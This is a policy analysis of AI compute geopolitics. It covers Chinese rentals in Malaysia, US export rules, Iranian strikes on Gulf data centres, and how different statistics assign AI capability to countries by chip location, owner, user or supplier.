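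American and Chinese companies both use data centers in Johor, sometimes in the same building. Oracle reportedly has a large cluster there for ByteDance. In *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, Aaron Lee (2026) expects Microsoft and Google to drive the next expansion of AI capacity in Malaysia.

Malaysia's government doesn't want to choose between the United States and China because both are major sources of investment. In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of all the investment Malaysia approved, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Across all industries, about 60 billion ringgit came from the United States, and about 38 billion each from China and Singapore.

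The boom has also strained power and water supplies. In 2024 a Johor committee rejected almost 30% of the data center applications it considered, and in late 2025 state officials said they had stopped approving the types that use the most water. Protests over one Johor complex were the first of their kind in Malaysia, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026). In Selangor, the richest state, data centers have become a party political issue.

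Malaysia's data centers use only a small fraction of the electricity planned for them. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23,500 megawatts. The national power company, Tenaga Nasional, had approved 8,300 megawatts for 59 projects and connected 4,500, but the projects were drawing only 1,054, according to Huxiu. Malaysia can therefore still block or delay most of the planned capacity without disrupting a working data center. A shortage of large transformers, which take 29 to 48 months to arrive, may delay some of it anyway.

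Some operators may never have intended to use all the power they reserved. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators signed up for large amounts of power to lock in the price, even at the risk of a penalty, and set aside half of that power for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia might not be built because of the US rule. He is one anonymous source, but if he is right, the rule will ease Malaysia's power shortage while hurting the industry.

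### Malaysia's chip controls

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. A month earlier, the ministry had said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. The permit requirement made smuggling riskier but didn't affect rentals, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor doesn't move them across a border.

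On 12 November, shortly before the US rule came out, AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the Malaysian government was considering a law to let it monitor data centers, including their use of powerful chips. This suggests that officials had no reliable way to find out who was using the chips in Johor. The next day, bankers said that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

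In the government's response to the rule of 16 November, Johari said that data center operators should follow it. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule applied to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The question about third parties matters most to operators with Chinese tenants.

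A week later, Malaysia was helping to enforce an American blacklist. The United States had put Megaspeed and six related entities on its Entity List, three of them listed under Malaysia. Mustaffa reports that the trade ministry, through Malaysia's investment agency, told data center operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of them, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. It is unclear whether an operator that ignored the notice would break Malaysian law.

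Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would still let companies from China or elsewhere invest and produce chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking mainly about chips that factories in Malaysia make for export, whereas the November rule covers chips that go into data centers, and Malaysia cannot waive it. He said of the American conditions that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip and electronics industries.

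Noah Tan predicted in May that host countries would object to controls on cloud services because the controls cost them revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. Malaysia's objections have so far been mild. The United States has threatened trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, and it could discourage investment by the American companies that are Malaysia's largest foreign investors.

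### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Singapore has little room for data centers, but many rental contracts go through companies registered there. ByteDance's Norwegian lease is in the name of a Singaporean subsidiary, and the developer that flew its hard drives to Malaysia also used one at first. Singapore can therefore investigate companies whose chips are elsewhere. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. Its authorities are also investigating Megaspeed.

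Thailand has been more welcoming to Chinese investment. In 2026 it approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) ByteDance project to add servers for TikTok, according to Yicai Global. The project is worth about four-fifths of all the data center and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in nine months. Even with Thai approval, ByteDance still needs a US licence to buy restricted chips.

Indosat, an Indonesian company, owned the chips that INF Tech rented in Indonesia. Indonesia's regulators and courts can put pressure on Indosat much more easily than Malaysia's can on Oracle. But Moonshot made the country's best-known recent decision about rented chips when it scrapped its $150 million deal there after the US rule came out, and the Indonesian government had no visible part in that decision.

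### How the Iran war damaged data centers in the Gulf

Chips in a foreign country are also exposed to that country's wars. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. This was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data center, according to GDN Online's *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*.

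AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites that back one another up. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Most customers had planned for the loss of only one, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Three large Emirati banks, several payment and software companies and the ride and delivery service Careem reported disruptions, according to Tom's Hardware. AWS advised customers to move their work out of the affected regions.

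In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that satellite images showed damage to two data centers there.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore several damaged sites in Bahrain or one of its zones in the UAE. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or copies, but AWS could not recover data that existed only at the lost sites (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). More than six months after the first strikes, it was still working on the other damaged zones. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) attributes the loss to the March drones. But only one zone in Bahrain failed in March, so the July missiles probably did much of the damage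 there.

Nobody has published how much AI work was running at these sites. According to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), the US military uses Anthropic's Claude through AWS, but the effect of the March strikes on military computing was unknown. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* claims, without giving evidence, that the AWS infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing American targeting data. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says Iran probably didn't know whether the data centers did military work.

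No AI developer has announced that it moved training or inference out of the Gulf because of the strikes. All the reported damage was to Amazon's sites, and OpenAI's data center in Abu Dhabi had not opened. A developer that serves users from a damaged region can send their requests elsewhere if it can find enough chips, but it couldn't quickly replace a large training cluster while chips are scarce. At Stargate UAE's average cost per megawatt, its first 200 megawatts alone would be worth about $6 billion.

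The war has affected plans for AI in the Gulf more than existing work there. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Emirati officials have since considered missile interceptors, underground buildings and data centers inside mountains, according to The Straits Times. A security company told Fattah and colleagues that perimeter walls, server protection and similar measures could add 5% to 7% to a data center's cost. That would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion for the $30 billion first phase, not including air defences.

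American companies have kept expanding in Saudi Arabia. Amazon promised up to 50 megawatts in the country's first AI zone by 2028, and Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi cloud region would open in November 2026.

Iran chose its targets largely by the nationality of their owners. CSIS describes an Iranian list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including facilities of AWS, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The Gulf governments had wanted the data centers for their economies, but hosting them also exposed these governments to the risks of American military policy. CSIS adds that Washington did not meaningfully consult them before the war.

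### Data embassies

Some governments have offered foreign data special legal status, partly to reassure customers who worry about the host's powers. A data embassy is a state's data stored in another country, under an agreement that protects the premises much as international law protects an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017, so that Estonia's digital government could keep running if someone attacked the country or destroyed the servers there. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter Estonia's part of the data center without permission.

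Gulf states have tried to extend the idea to commercial data. A 2018 Bahraini decree allows certain foreign cloud customers to keep their data under their own country's law. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three versions of the arrangement. A foreign government could run a data center for its own use, a company could operate one under an agreement with a foreign government, or an ordinary provider could host foreign customers' data under the law of a country they chose.

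This kind of status would protect an AI developer mainly from the host's courts and police. It would not override US export rules, which follow the chips, so a Chinese developer in a Saudi hub could still need its provider to have an American licence. It would not prevent a missile strike either, and Bahrain's decree did not prevent one. RUSI argues that the strikes weaken the case for keeping all of a country's data at home, because a cloud company with sites in many countries can move its customers' work out of a war zone. Estonia keeps copies of its data in Luxembourg for the same reason. But if enemies attack American cloud companies wherever they operate, customers who move to another of the same company's sites may still face some of the danger.

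### Do hosts gain an AI capability of their own?

Investment totals overstate what a host gains, because much of the money pays for chips and servers from abroad. Building data centers trains local engineers, electricians and managers, but finished data centers need few staff. Some of those jobs also depend on foreign tenants. A project manager who left a China-linked AI computing company in Johor in October told Mustaffa that he might have to change industries. Malaysia has also given data center investors tax allowances, which reduce its tax revenue from them in the early years.

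Having chips nearby doesn't help local developers much, since a Malaysian start-up can rent chips in Singapore or Virginia with little extra delay. It helps more when a local company owns chips and can train models on them. YTL comes closest to this in Malaysia, with an AI data center in Johor and a Malaysian language model called ILMU, which it launched in 2025.

The UAE has gone much further. It has its own model developers, including the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026. The UAE also has more bargaining power than Malaysia. In 2026 the Trump administration let G42 and certain other companies buy advanced chips without asking for permission each time, according to Fattah and colleagues, whereas Malaysia got a new licence requirement.

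But even G42, the UAE's leading AI company, has built up four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*. Its American chips are safer from Iranian drones, but the United States has much more power over them than the UAE does.

If the foreign tenants and chip owners left, Malaysia would keep buildings, grid connections and trained staff, which would help it attract new tenants but would not be enough to train a model. The UAE would still have some chips, developers who could use them, and money to buy more if Washington allowed the sale.

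## How do existing statistics assign AI capability to countries?

The statistics people use to rank countries in AI count different things. Some assign chips to the country where they are located, and some to the country of the company that owns them. Others count models or cloud data centers. Counting chips by owner, the United States has about 14 times as much AI compute as China, but it has less than twice as many notable new models. One census of cloud data centers put China ahead.

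Many of the figures also come from the same source, the research group Epoch AI. Stanford University, a bank and the Federal Reserve often use the same data, so when they publish similar numbers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Counting chips where they are

The best-known figures on where AI computing power is located come from Epoch AI's database of over 500 large chip clusters. Epoch AI found the clusters in news stories, company announcements and existing lists, looked up each one's chips, owner and location, and calculated its computing power. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese banking group MUFG, includes a chart based on Epoch AI's data that gives the United States 75% of the world's leading AI compute and China 15%.

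The database covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total in March 2025, although Epoch AI thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. A country's share therefore depends partly on how much its companies reveal. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, warned that the Chinese figures included only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound. Epoch AI has since replaced the database with one that tracks individual data centers, most of them American.

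MUFG writes that the United States "controls" its 75%, but the data show only where the machines are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the database, cautions that location doesn't necessarily determine who uses the computing power, because customers can rent many of the systems remotely. The data would count a cluster in Malaysia as Malaysian even if all its tenants were Chinese.

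Epoch AI published a more complete estimate of where AI compute is located in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic chip production. It found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The 10% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 15%, because the two estimates cover different periods and use different methods.

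*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, describes a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs records. An estimate of the value of the chips that stayed in Malaysia could change by billions of dollars depending on which country's records the researcher used.

### Counting chips by owner or user

Epoch AI's data on chip owners start with estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied. Epoch AI then divides those chips among owners, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. By this count, five American companies owned about 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

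Epoch AI's data include private clusters, unlike statistics based on cloud services, but Epoch AI has to guess who owns some of the chips. Its *Methodology* (2026) says it assigns every Huawei AI chip to Chinese customers because it has seen no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Epoch AI gives separate totals only for the largest American owners and for China. The world total includes chips owned by British or Emirati companies, but the published figures don't show how many.

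A country's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calculates from the same data on chip owners that China has about 11% of the world's AI compute when measured in gigawatts, the electrical power that the chips need. That is twice its share of computing power, so Chinese companies' chips must need about twice as much electricity as the world average for the same amount of computing. Measuring in gigawatts therefore gives countries with inefficient chips a larger share than measuring in computing power does.

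Counting compute by user shows who can use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American laboratories were using in December 2025, including both owned and rented chips.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
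| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five account for about 6.1 million, or 31% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they would almost disappear from a ranking of owners. The American total would hardly change, however, because they rent mainly from American companies. Counting by user instead of owner makes a big difference to national totals only when the user and owner have different nationalities. This is the case in most large Chinese rentals abroad, but the explorer doesn't yet include any Chinese developers.

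### Counting notable models

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 50 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count uses Epoch AI's list of models that advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or were widely cited. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive.

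A country gets credit for a model if at least one author on the paper presenting it works at an institution there, regardless of where the developer trained the model. Alibaba released 11 of the notable models in 2025 and ByteDance 3. Both companies were reportedly training their best models partly in Southeast Asia, but neither Malaysia nor Singapore appears in the country chart. For Chinese developers, this method therefore gives nearly the same results as the headquarters test.

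Assigning a country is less straightforward for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent. The AI Index counts DeepMind's work as Google's when it ranks organisations. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, but the index credited the United Kingdom with only one, so it did not count at least 11 of Google's models as British.

Each model also counts as one, however powerful it is, so a country could rise in the ranking by releasing several modest models instead of one excellent one. A model that nobody outside the laboratory has heard of isn't counted, which matters more now that the leading American laboratories keep their strongest models for internal use.

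Other groups use the same data but treat international teams differently. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each system to the country where its authors' primary organisation is located. The writer Dror Poleg, in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, adds up notable models' training compute and splits a multinational model's compute equally between countries. Under Stanford's method, a model by authors at Chinese and Singaporean institutions would count once for each country. Our World in Data would count it for only one of them, and Poleg would give each country half of the training compute.

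The AI Index also gives the number of data centers in each country, from a different source. The United States has 5,427, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. Stanford HAI warns that the counts don't reflect the data centers' size or computing capacity. This warning is important because the counts rank Germany and the United Kingdom above China.

### Cloud regions and "compute sovereignty"

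In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere, checked what a developer could rent in each country. In October 2023, they examined the websites of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They counted "cloud regions", which are groups of linked data centers in one area, and recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered.

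They found 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 of which offered at least one of the AI chips they were looking for. China had 27 of these regions and the United States had 22. But most of the Chinese regions offered only the V100, from 2017. The newer A100 was available in 18 American regions and 9 Chinese ones. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

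The census could not show how many chips were in a region. The ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip, but none would or could provide figures. The researchers also left out smaller cloud companies, Google's own AI chips, and private clusters such as Meta's. The census is therefore a better guide to where a small company or university can rent chips than to which country has the most computing power.

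*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, assesses which countries have "compute sovereignty" on three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A country can do well on one level and badly on another. For example, a cloud region in Germany that Microsoft owns and fills with Nvidia chips would be German on the first level but American on the other two.

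The new census covered nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Some of the increase since 2023 must come from adding three providers rather than from new data centers.

None of the three levels includes the customer's nationality. If Tencent, a Chinese company, rented every chip in an Oracle region in Malaysia, the region would still count as Malaysian by territory and American by owner and chip supplier.

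Richardson and colleagues criticise the 2023 census and Epoch AI's cluster data for comparing countries mainly by the data centers on their territory, because the operator's home government may also have legal authority over a data center. Their own study classified 775 projects outside the United States by the operator's nationality, but this method doesn't reveal foreign tenants either.

### One Norwegian data center under every rule

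Different rules would assign the chips that ByteDance rents in Glomfjord, Norway, to different countries. An American company designed them, the British company Nscale owns them, and the tenant, Spring, is a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

| What decides the country | Who counts this way | Country credited |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Epoch AI (chip imports), Epoch AI (clusters), Lehdonvirta and colleagues | Norway |
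| Owner of the chips | Epoch AI (chip owners) | United Kingdom |
| Operator of the data center | Richardson and colleagues | United Kingdom |
| Owner of the cloud data center | Hawkins and colleagues | United Kingdom |
| Supplier of the chips | Hawkins and colleagues | United States |
| Developer using the chips | Epoch AI (chip users) | China |
| Authors' institutions, for a notable model trained there | Stanford HAI | China, plus Singapore if an author's institution is there |
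| Authors' primary organisation, for a large model trained there | Our World in Data | China |
| Equal split between the authors' countries, for a notable model trained there | Poleg | China, or half each to China and Singapore |
| Company that signed the rental contract | None of these | Singapore |

Five countries have some claim to the same chips. The table applies each rule as written, but most published figures would omit this cluster. Nscale was not one of the six cloud companies in the 2023 census, which found no AI chips for rent in Norway. Epoch AI doesn't publish a separate total for British owners, and its user figures leave out ByteDance. The model counts would include work done at Glomfjord only if ByteDance had trained a qualifying model there, and even then they would not list Norway.

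### Where double counting arises

Each chip has one location and one owner, so a ranking based on only one of these counts it once. Combining figures from different rankings can count the same chip more than once. For example, adding Norway's chips by location to Britain's by owner and China's by user would count the 2,304 chips in Glomfjord three times, as 6,912.

The same mistake would be far larger with American laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic together use about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of which already appear in the owners data under Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026), from the investment firm Air Street Capital, avoids the problem by counting chips under their owner or operator and not again under the tenant.

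Comparisons between the United States and China can contain a less obvious version of this error. Suppose an analyst credits China with the chips it owns or rents, and the United States with all the chips its companies own. Both totals then include any chips that Oracle rents to Tencent. A fair comparison would subtract them from the American total, but nobody has published how many American-owned chips Chinese companies rent.

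### What economists do about the same problem

Economists have long published some statistics that count a foreign-owned factory where it stands and others that count it where its owner lives. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what is produced within a country. Gross national income (GNI) adds the income that residents receive from abroad and subtracts the income that foreigners earn in the country. Ireland's GDP is much larger than its GNI because foreign companies make large profits there.

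Nscale's profit at Glomfjord is part of Norway's GDP but counts toward Britain's national income. Whatever Nscale then pays to Aker, its largest shareholder, becomes Norwegian income. GDP therefore resembles a count of chips by location, and national income resembles a count by owner. Neither resembles a count by user, because the national accounts treat ByteDance's subsidiary only as a customer buying a service from Norway.

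International banking has a pair of statistics closer to the headquarters test. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, publishes figures by residence and by nationality. If the London branch of a Japanese bank lends to a company in Brazil, the loan counts as British by residence and Japanese by nationality. The nationality figures combine a bank's offices around the world and leave out loans between them.

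The Bank for International Settlements also publishes figures that assign a loan to the country of whoever is ultimately responsible for repaying it. If ByteDance guaranteed a foreign bank's loan to Spring, those figures could move the loan from Singapore to China. US export rules similarly apply to a subsidiary based on its ultimate parent. Economists don't need to choose one set of figures as the true measure of international banking, because they use the figures by residence to follow money across borders and the figures by nationality to see which country's banks would bear the losses.

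The comparison works well for chips but badly for models. When Norway pays a pound of profit to Britain, Norway no longer has it, so world GDP and world GNI are equal apart from errors in the data. But a developer can copy a model's weights from Norway to Beijing and keep the original, so that both places have the whole model. If the developer publishes the weights, every country can have it. A statistic that credited a model to every country with a copy would therefore show the world's capability growing whenever the model was copied to another country.

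A country that has a copy of a good model's weights still needs chips to run it, and with very few chips it can answer only a few users at a time. Statistics on chips and statistics on models therefore measure different parts of a country's AI capability, so neither can replace the other.

### How far four countries move

The table gives the latest figures for each rule. The percentages are shares of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The exceptions are the first-row percentages for the United States and China, which are Epoch AI's own estimates of chips sold since 2022.

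| Rule | United States | China | Malaysia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | 72% | About 10% | At least 1.4% | At least 0.03% |
| Owner of chips | At least 71% | Just over 5% | No figure | No figure |
| User of chips | At least 31% | About 14% | No figure | No figure |
| Designer of chips | About 95% | At most about 5% | None | None |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | None listed | None listed |
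| Cloud regions with AI chips, 2023 | 22 of 101 | 27 of 101 | 1 of 101 | 0 of 101 |

The designer figures follow from Epoch AI's method, which assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese owners. Those owners have just over 5% of the total, so Huawei can't have supplied more than that. American companies designed all the other chips in the data.

The United States leads in every row except the cloud census. Its lead over China is about 14 to 1 by owner and 7 to 1 by location, but only 1.7 to 1 in notable models. Its user figure is low because it covers only five laboratories, so it is not directly comparable with China's. King puts the main American cloud providers' share of all AI compute at about 80%, higher than the 71% for the five largest owners.

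China's share of compute almost triples, to 14%, when we count by user instead of owner. That figure is based on ChinaTalk's middle estimate and includes both rented and smuggled chips. On the lowest estimates, which leave out smuggling, it would be nearer 9%. With either figure, China's position depends more than America's on whether we count by user or owner.

Malaysia had at least 282,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, the amount at one Johor campus. Nobody has published how many of the country's chips Malaysian companies own or how many Malaysian developers use. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked records of who the chip customers were, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia had asked Washington for the importers' names. Its share would probably shrink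 to very little if chips were assigned to countries by owner or user, since most of the known large clusters serve foreign companies, but there isn't enough data to calculate it.

In *AI supply chain country report*, a Cambridge University study, Liu and Turobov (2026) find similar shifts across the wider AI industry, from raw materials to finished models. They divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record which ones each country's companies or territory are involved in. Switzerland has nine positions when counted by company headquarters but one when counted by activity on its territory. Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by territory. They add that neither kind of link proves that the government has control.

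Unlike most countries that host foreign AI companies, the UAE could gain from an owner rule. Most of G42's computing capacity is in the United States, so counting by owner would credit the UAE with five times as much of that capacity as counting by location would. But no source gives a total for the UAE, and the 0.03% in the table covers only the chips that Microsoft had installed there by November 2025.

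Which country is credited with OpenAI's data center in Abu Dhabi will soon depend on the method of counting. Its first phase would equal about 1.3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If G42 owns the chips, as Epoch AI thinks likely, this compute will count toward the UAE's total by location and by owner, but toward the United States' total by user. A ranking based on announcements would put the UAE higher still. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of planned capacity there, more than for any other single project it names outside the United States, China and Europe.

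## Does AI capability belong to the developer's home country or to the country with the chips?

OpenAI's data center in Abu Dhabi can count as Emirati or American partly because "AI capability" has several meanings. It can mean having a trained model, being able to train the next one, being able to run many copies, or being able to do these things in a crisis. When a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, China ends up with the model. But Malaysia and the United States can each stop the company from training another one there, and in a war China could rely only on the chips at home.

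### Four kinds of capability

Having a trained model means having its weights and enough chips to run at least one copy. Running one copy takes little hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight B200 chips each. If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, anyone who can afford two of these servers can run it.

Training the next model takes thousands of chips, and also data, software and engineers who remember what went wrong last time.

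Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a country's total compute may be a better measure of AI leadership than the quality of its best model. He compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can make one excellent product, but not in large numbers. Similarly, China can put enough chips into a single training run to match a leading American model, but that leaves fewer for experiments, other laboratories and users. Heim also suggests thinking of AI systems as remote employees, whose number depends on how much compute a country has.

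A country has capability in a crisis if it can keep running or training models during a war, a blockade or a break in relations. For that it needs chips that no hostile government can reach, and the electricity and spare parts to keep them running. Chips rented abroad may add nothing in a war, even if they greatly increase what the country's developers can do in normal times.

### The case for the developer's home country

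On the headquarters view, capability belongs to the developer's home country because the developer takes home most of the lasting gains from training. The engineers who flew hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 brought back a model and left the servers behind. They also learned which data and settings worked, knowledge the data center's owner could not get just by renting out the machines.

The developer also collects the income from the model, though some of the profit may go abroad if the company has foreign shareholders. Tencent's largest shareholder, for example, has long been Prosus, an investment company listed in Amsterdam.

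BIS has built its controls on Chinese companies around this view since 2023, because it is worried about who ends up with the model.

An older argument about manufacturing supports the same conclusion. In the early 1990s, the economist Laura Tyson argued that the American economy still depended on the success of American multinationals, even as they expanded abroad. Tyson (2005) supported this with figures for 2001, when these companies still had 77% of their production, 79% of their capital spending and 74% of their employees in the United States.

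American AI laboratories seem to fit Tyson's pattern, since their largest known data centers are in the United States. Chinese developers fit it less well because, although most of their engineers are in China, perhaps half of their large-scale pre-training happens abroad.

### The case for the host country

Lehdonvirta and colleagues make the fullest case that AI capability belongs to the country with the chips. They argue that a government can enforce its rules more easily on a data center in its own territory than on one abroad, where other governments may contest its orders. The United States can regulate many leading developers because they are based there, and the European Union can regulate companies that want European customers. A country with neither advantage can still regulate the chips in its territory.

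International law supports claims by both the country with the chips and the developer's home country. Richardson and colleagues explain that the territorial principle lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory, while the nationality principle lets it claim authority over what its companies do abroad. They warn that actual control still depends on whether the government can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates.

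The host country has an advantage in stopping a data center because it needs little cooperation to do so. It can have the electricity cut off without asking the chip owner in London or the tenant in Beijing.

### The case for the supplier

On the supplier view, the United States decides who has AI capability. Neither the developer nor the host country can do much without chips, and American companies design the chips that provide about 95% of the world's AI computing power. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also require a licence for an Nvidia chip almost anywhere.

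The November rule also limits companies that try to avoid American chips by designing their own. Factories have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, and BIS has narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, which ways are available depends on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent company is based. A Chinese company therefore can't easily replace Nvidia's chips by sending its own design to a factory in Taiwan.

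The Bureau of Industry and Security presents this power as compatible with selling American technology widely. When it announced the rule, it said the United States wanted the world to adopt that technology for legitimate commercial purposes, but not to use it in ways that threaten American security.

Suppliers could have much more power in future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses chips that a supplier could disable remotely or that would work only in approved places. Such chips would concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, and the paper predicts that importing countries would resist them. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no "kill switch", so for now a supplier's main power is over future deliveries.

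Many governments now buy "sovereign" AI products, hoping to depend less on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI surveyed the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell for this purpose. It found that they can give a country more control over its infrastructure, data and locally run models, but that they often shift its dependence rather than end it. For example, a government that buys a sovereign cloud built on Nvidia chips still depends on Nvidia to supply them.

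### The case for dividing it

On the divided view, no single country has to own the whole capability. In *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, Huynh (2026) bases this argument on the political scientist Stephen Krasner's finding that states often have one kind of sovereignty but lack another. In the nineteenth century, for example, Ottoman rulers had full legal title to their territory while foreign creditors controlled their customs revenue.

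Huynh distinguishes three kinds of AI sovereignty: independence from outsiders, the ability to carry out one's own policies, and control over what crosses the border. Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centers, which gives it an alternative if either the United States or China threatens to cut it off. But this also exposes data in Malaysia to the laws of both countries.

The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on what the computing is used for. It would effectively exclude non-European cloud providers from sensitive work, while for less sensitive work it would mainly require the data to stay in Europe.

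American rules also mix the tests. Under the January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, BIS requires applicants to list remote users in China and seven other places, as well as users elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The November rule also depends on purpose, since it exempts commercial recommender systems.

Brookings (2026) recommends that governments map which foreign suppliers they rely on at each layer of the AI stack, from minerals and energy to models and talent, and then work on the weaknesses they can realistically fix. It calls this approach "managed interdependence".

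The divided view is both the easiest to defend and the easiest to misuse, because anyone who can choose the purpose after seeing the facts can credit the capability to whichever country they like. It is useful only if its defenders say beforehand which country has which capability.

### Who has what in Malaysia and the Emirates

The table does this for two common arrangements. It assumes that a non-Chinese company owns the chips in Malaysia and that they are American-designed.

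| Capability | Chinese company trains in Malaysia | American company runs a model in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Having the trained model | China, once the company has copied the weights home | United States |
| Training the next model | China, as long as Malaysia and the United States allow the rental | United States, mainly on chips at home |
| Running many copies | China, on its chips at home and on any it may still rent | United States, though the UAE can stop the copies on its soil |
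| Doing so in a crisis | China, but only on chips at home | United States on chips at home; the UAE might keep the chips but not the model |

Malaysia has none of the four capabilities in the Chinese company's case, although it can take some of them away. During training, the newest copy of the weights may exist only in Malaysia, but the government can't easily obtain it.

Microsoft already runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its own chips in the UAE. An Emirati hospital that uses one of these models gets its answers but not its weights. The UAE may gain a lot from this, since a country can benefit from AI it cannot produce, as it can from imported medicines.

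The UAE would be in a stronger position at Stargate UAE if G42 owns the chips there, as Epoch AI thinks likely. If OpenAI left, G42 could use the chips to run the Emirati model Falcon or any model with published weights. The UAE could then run many copies of a model, though probably a weaker one than OpenAI's.

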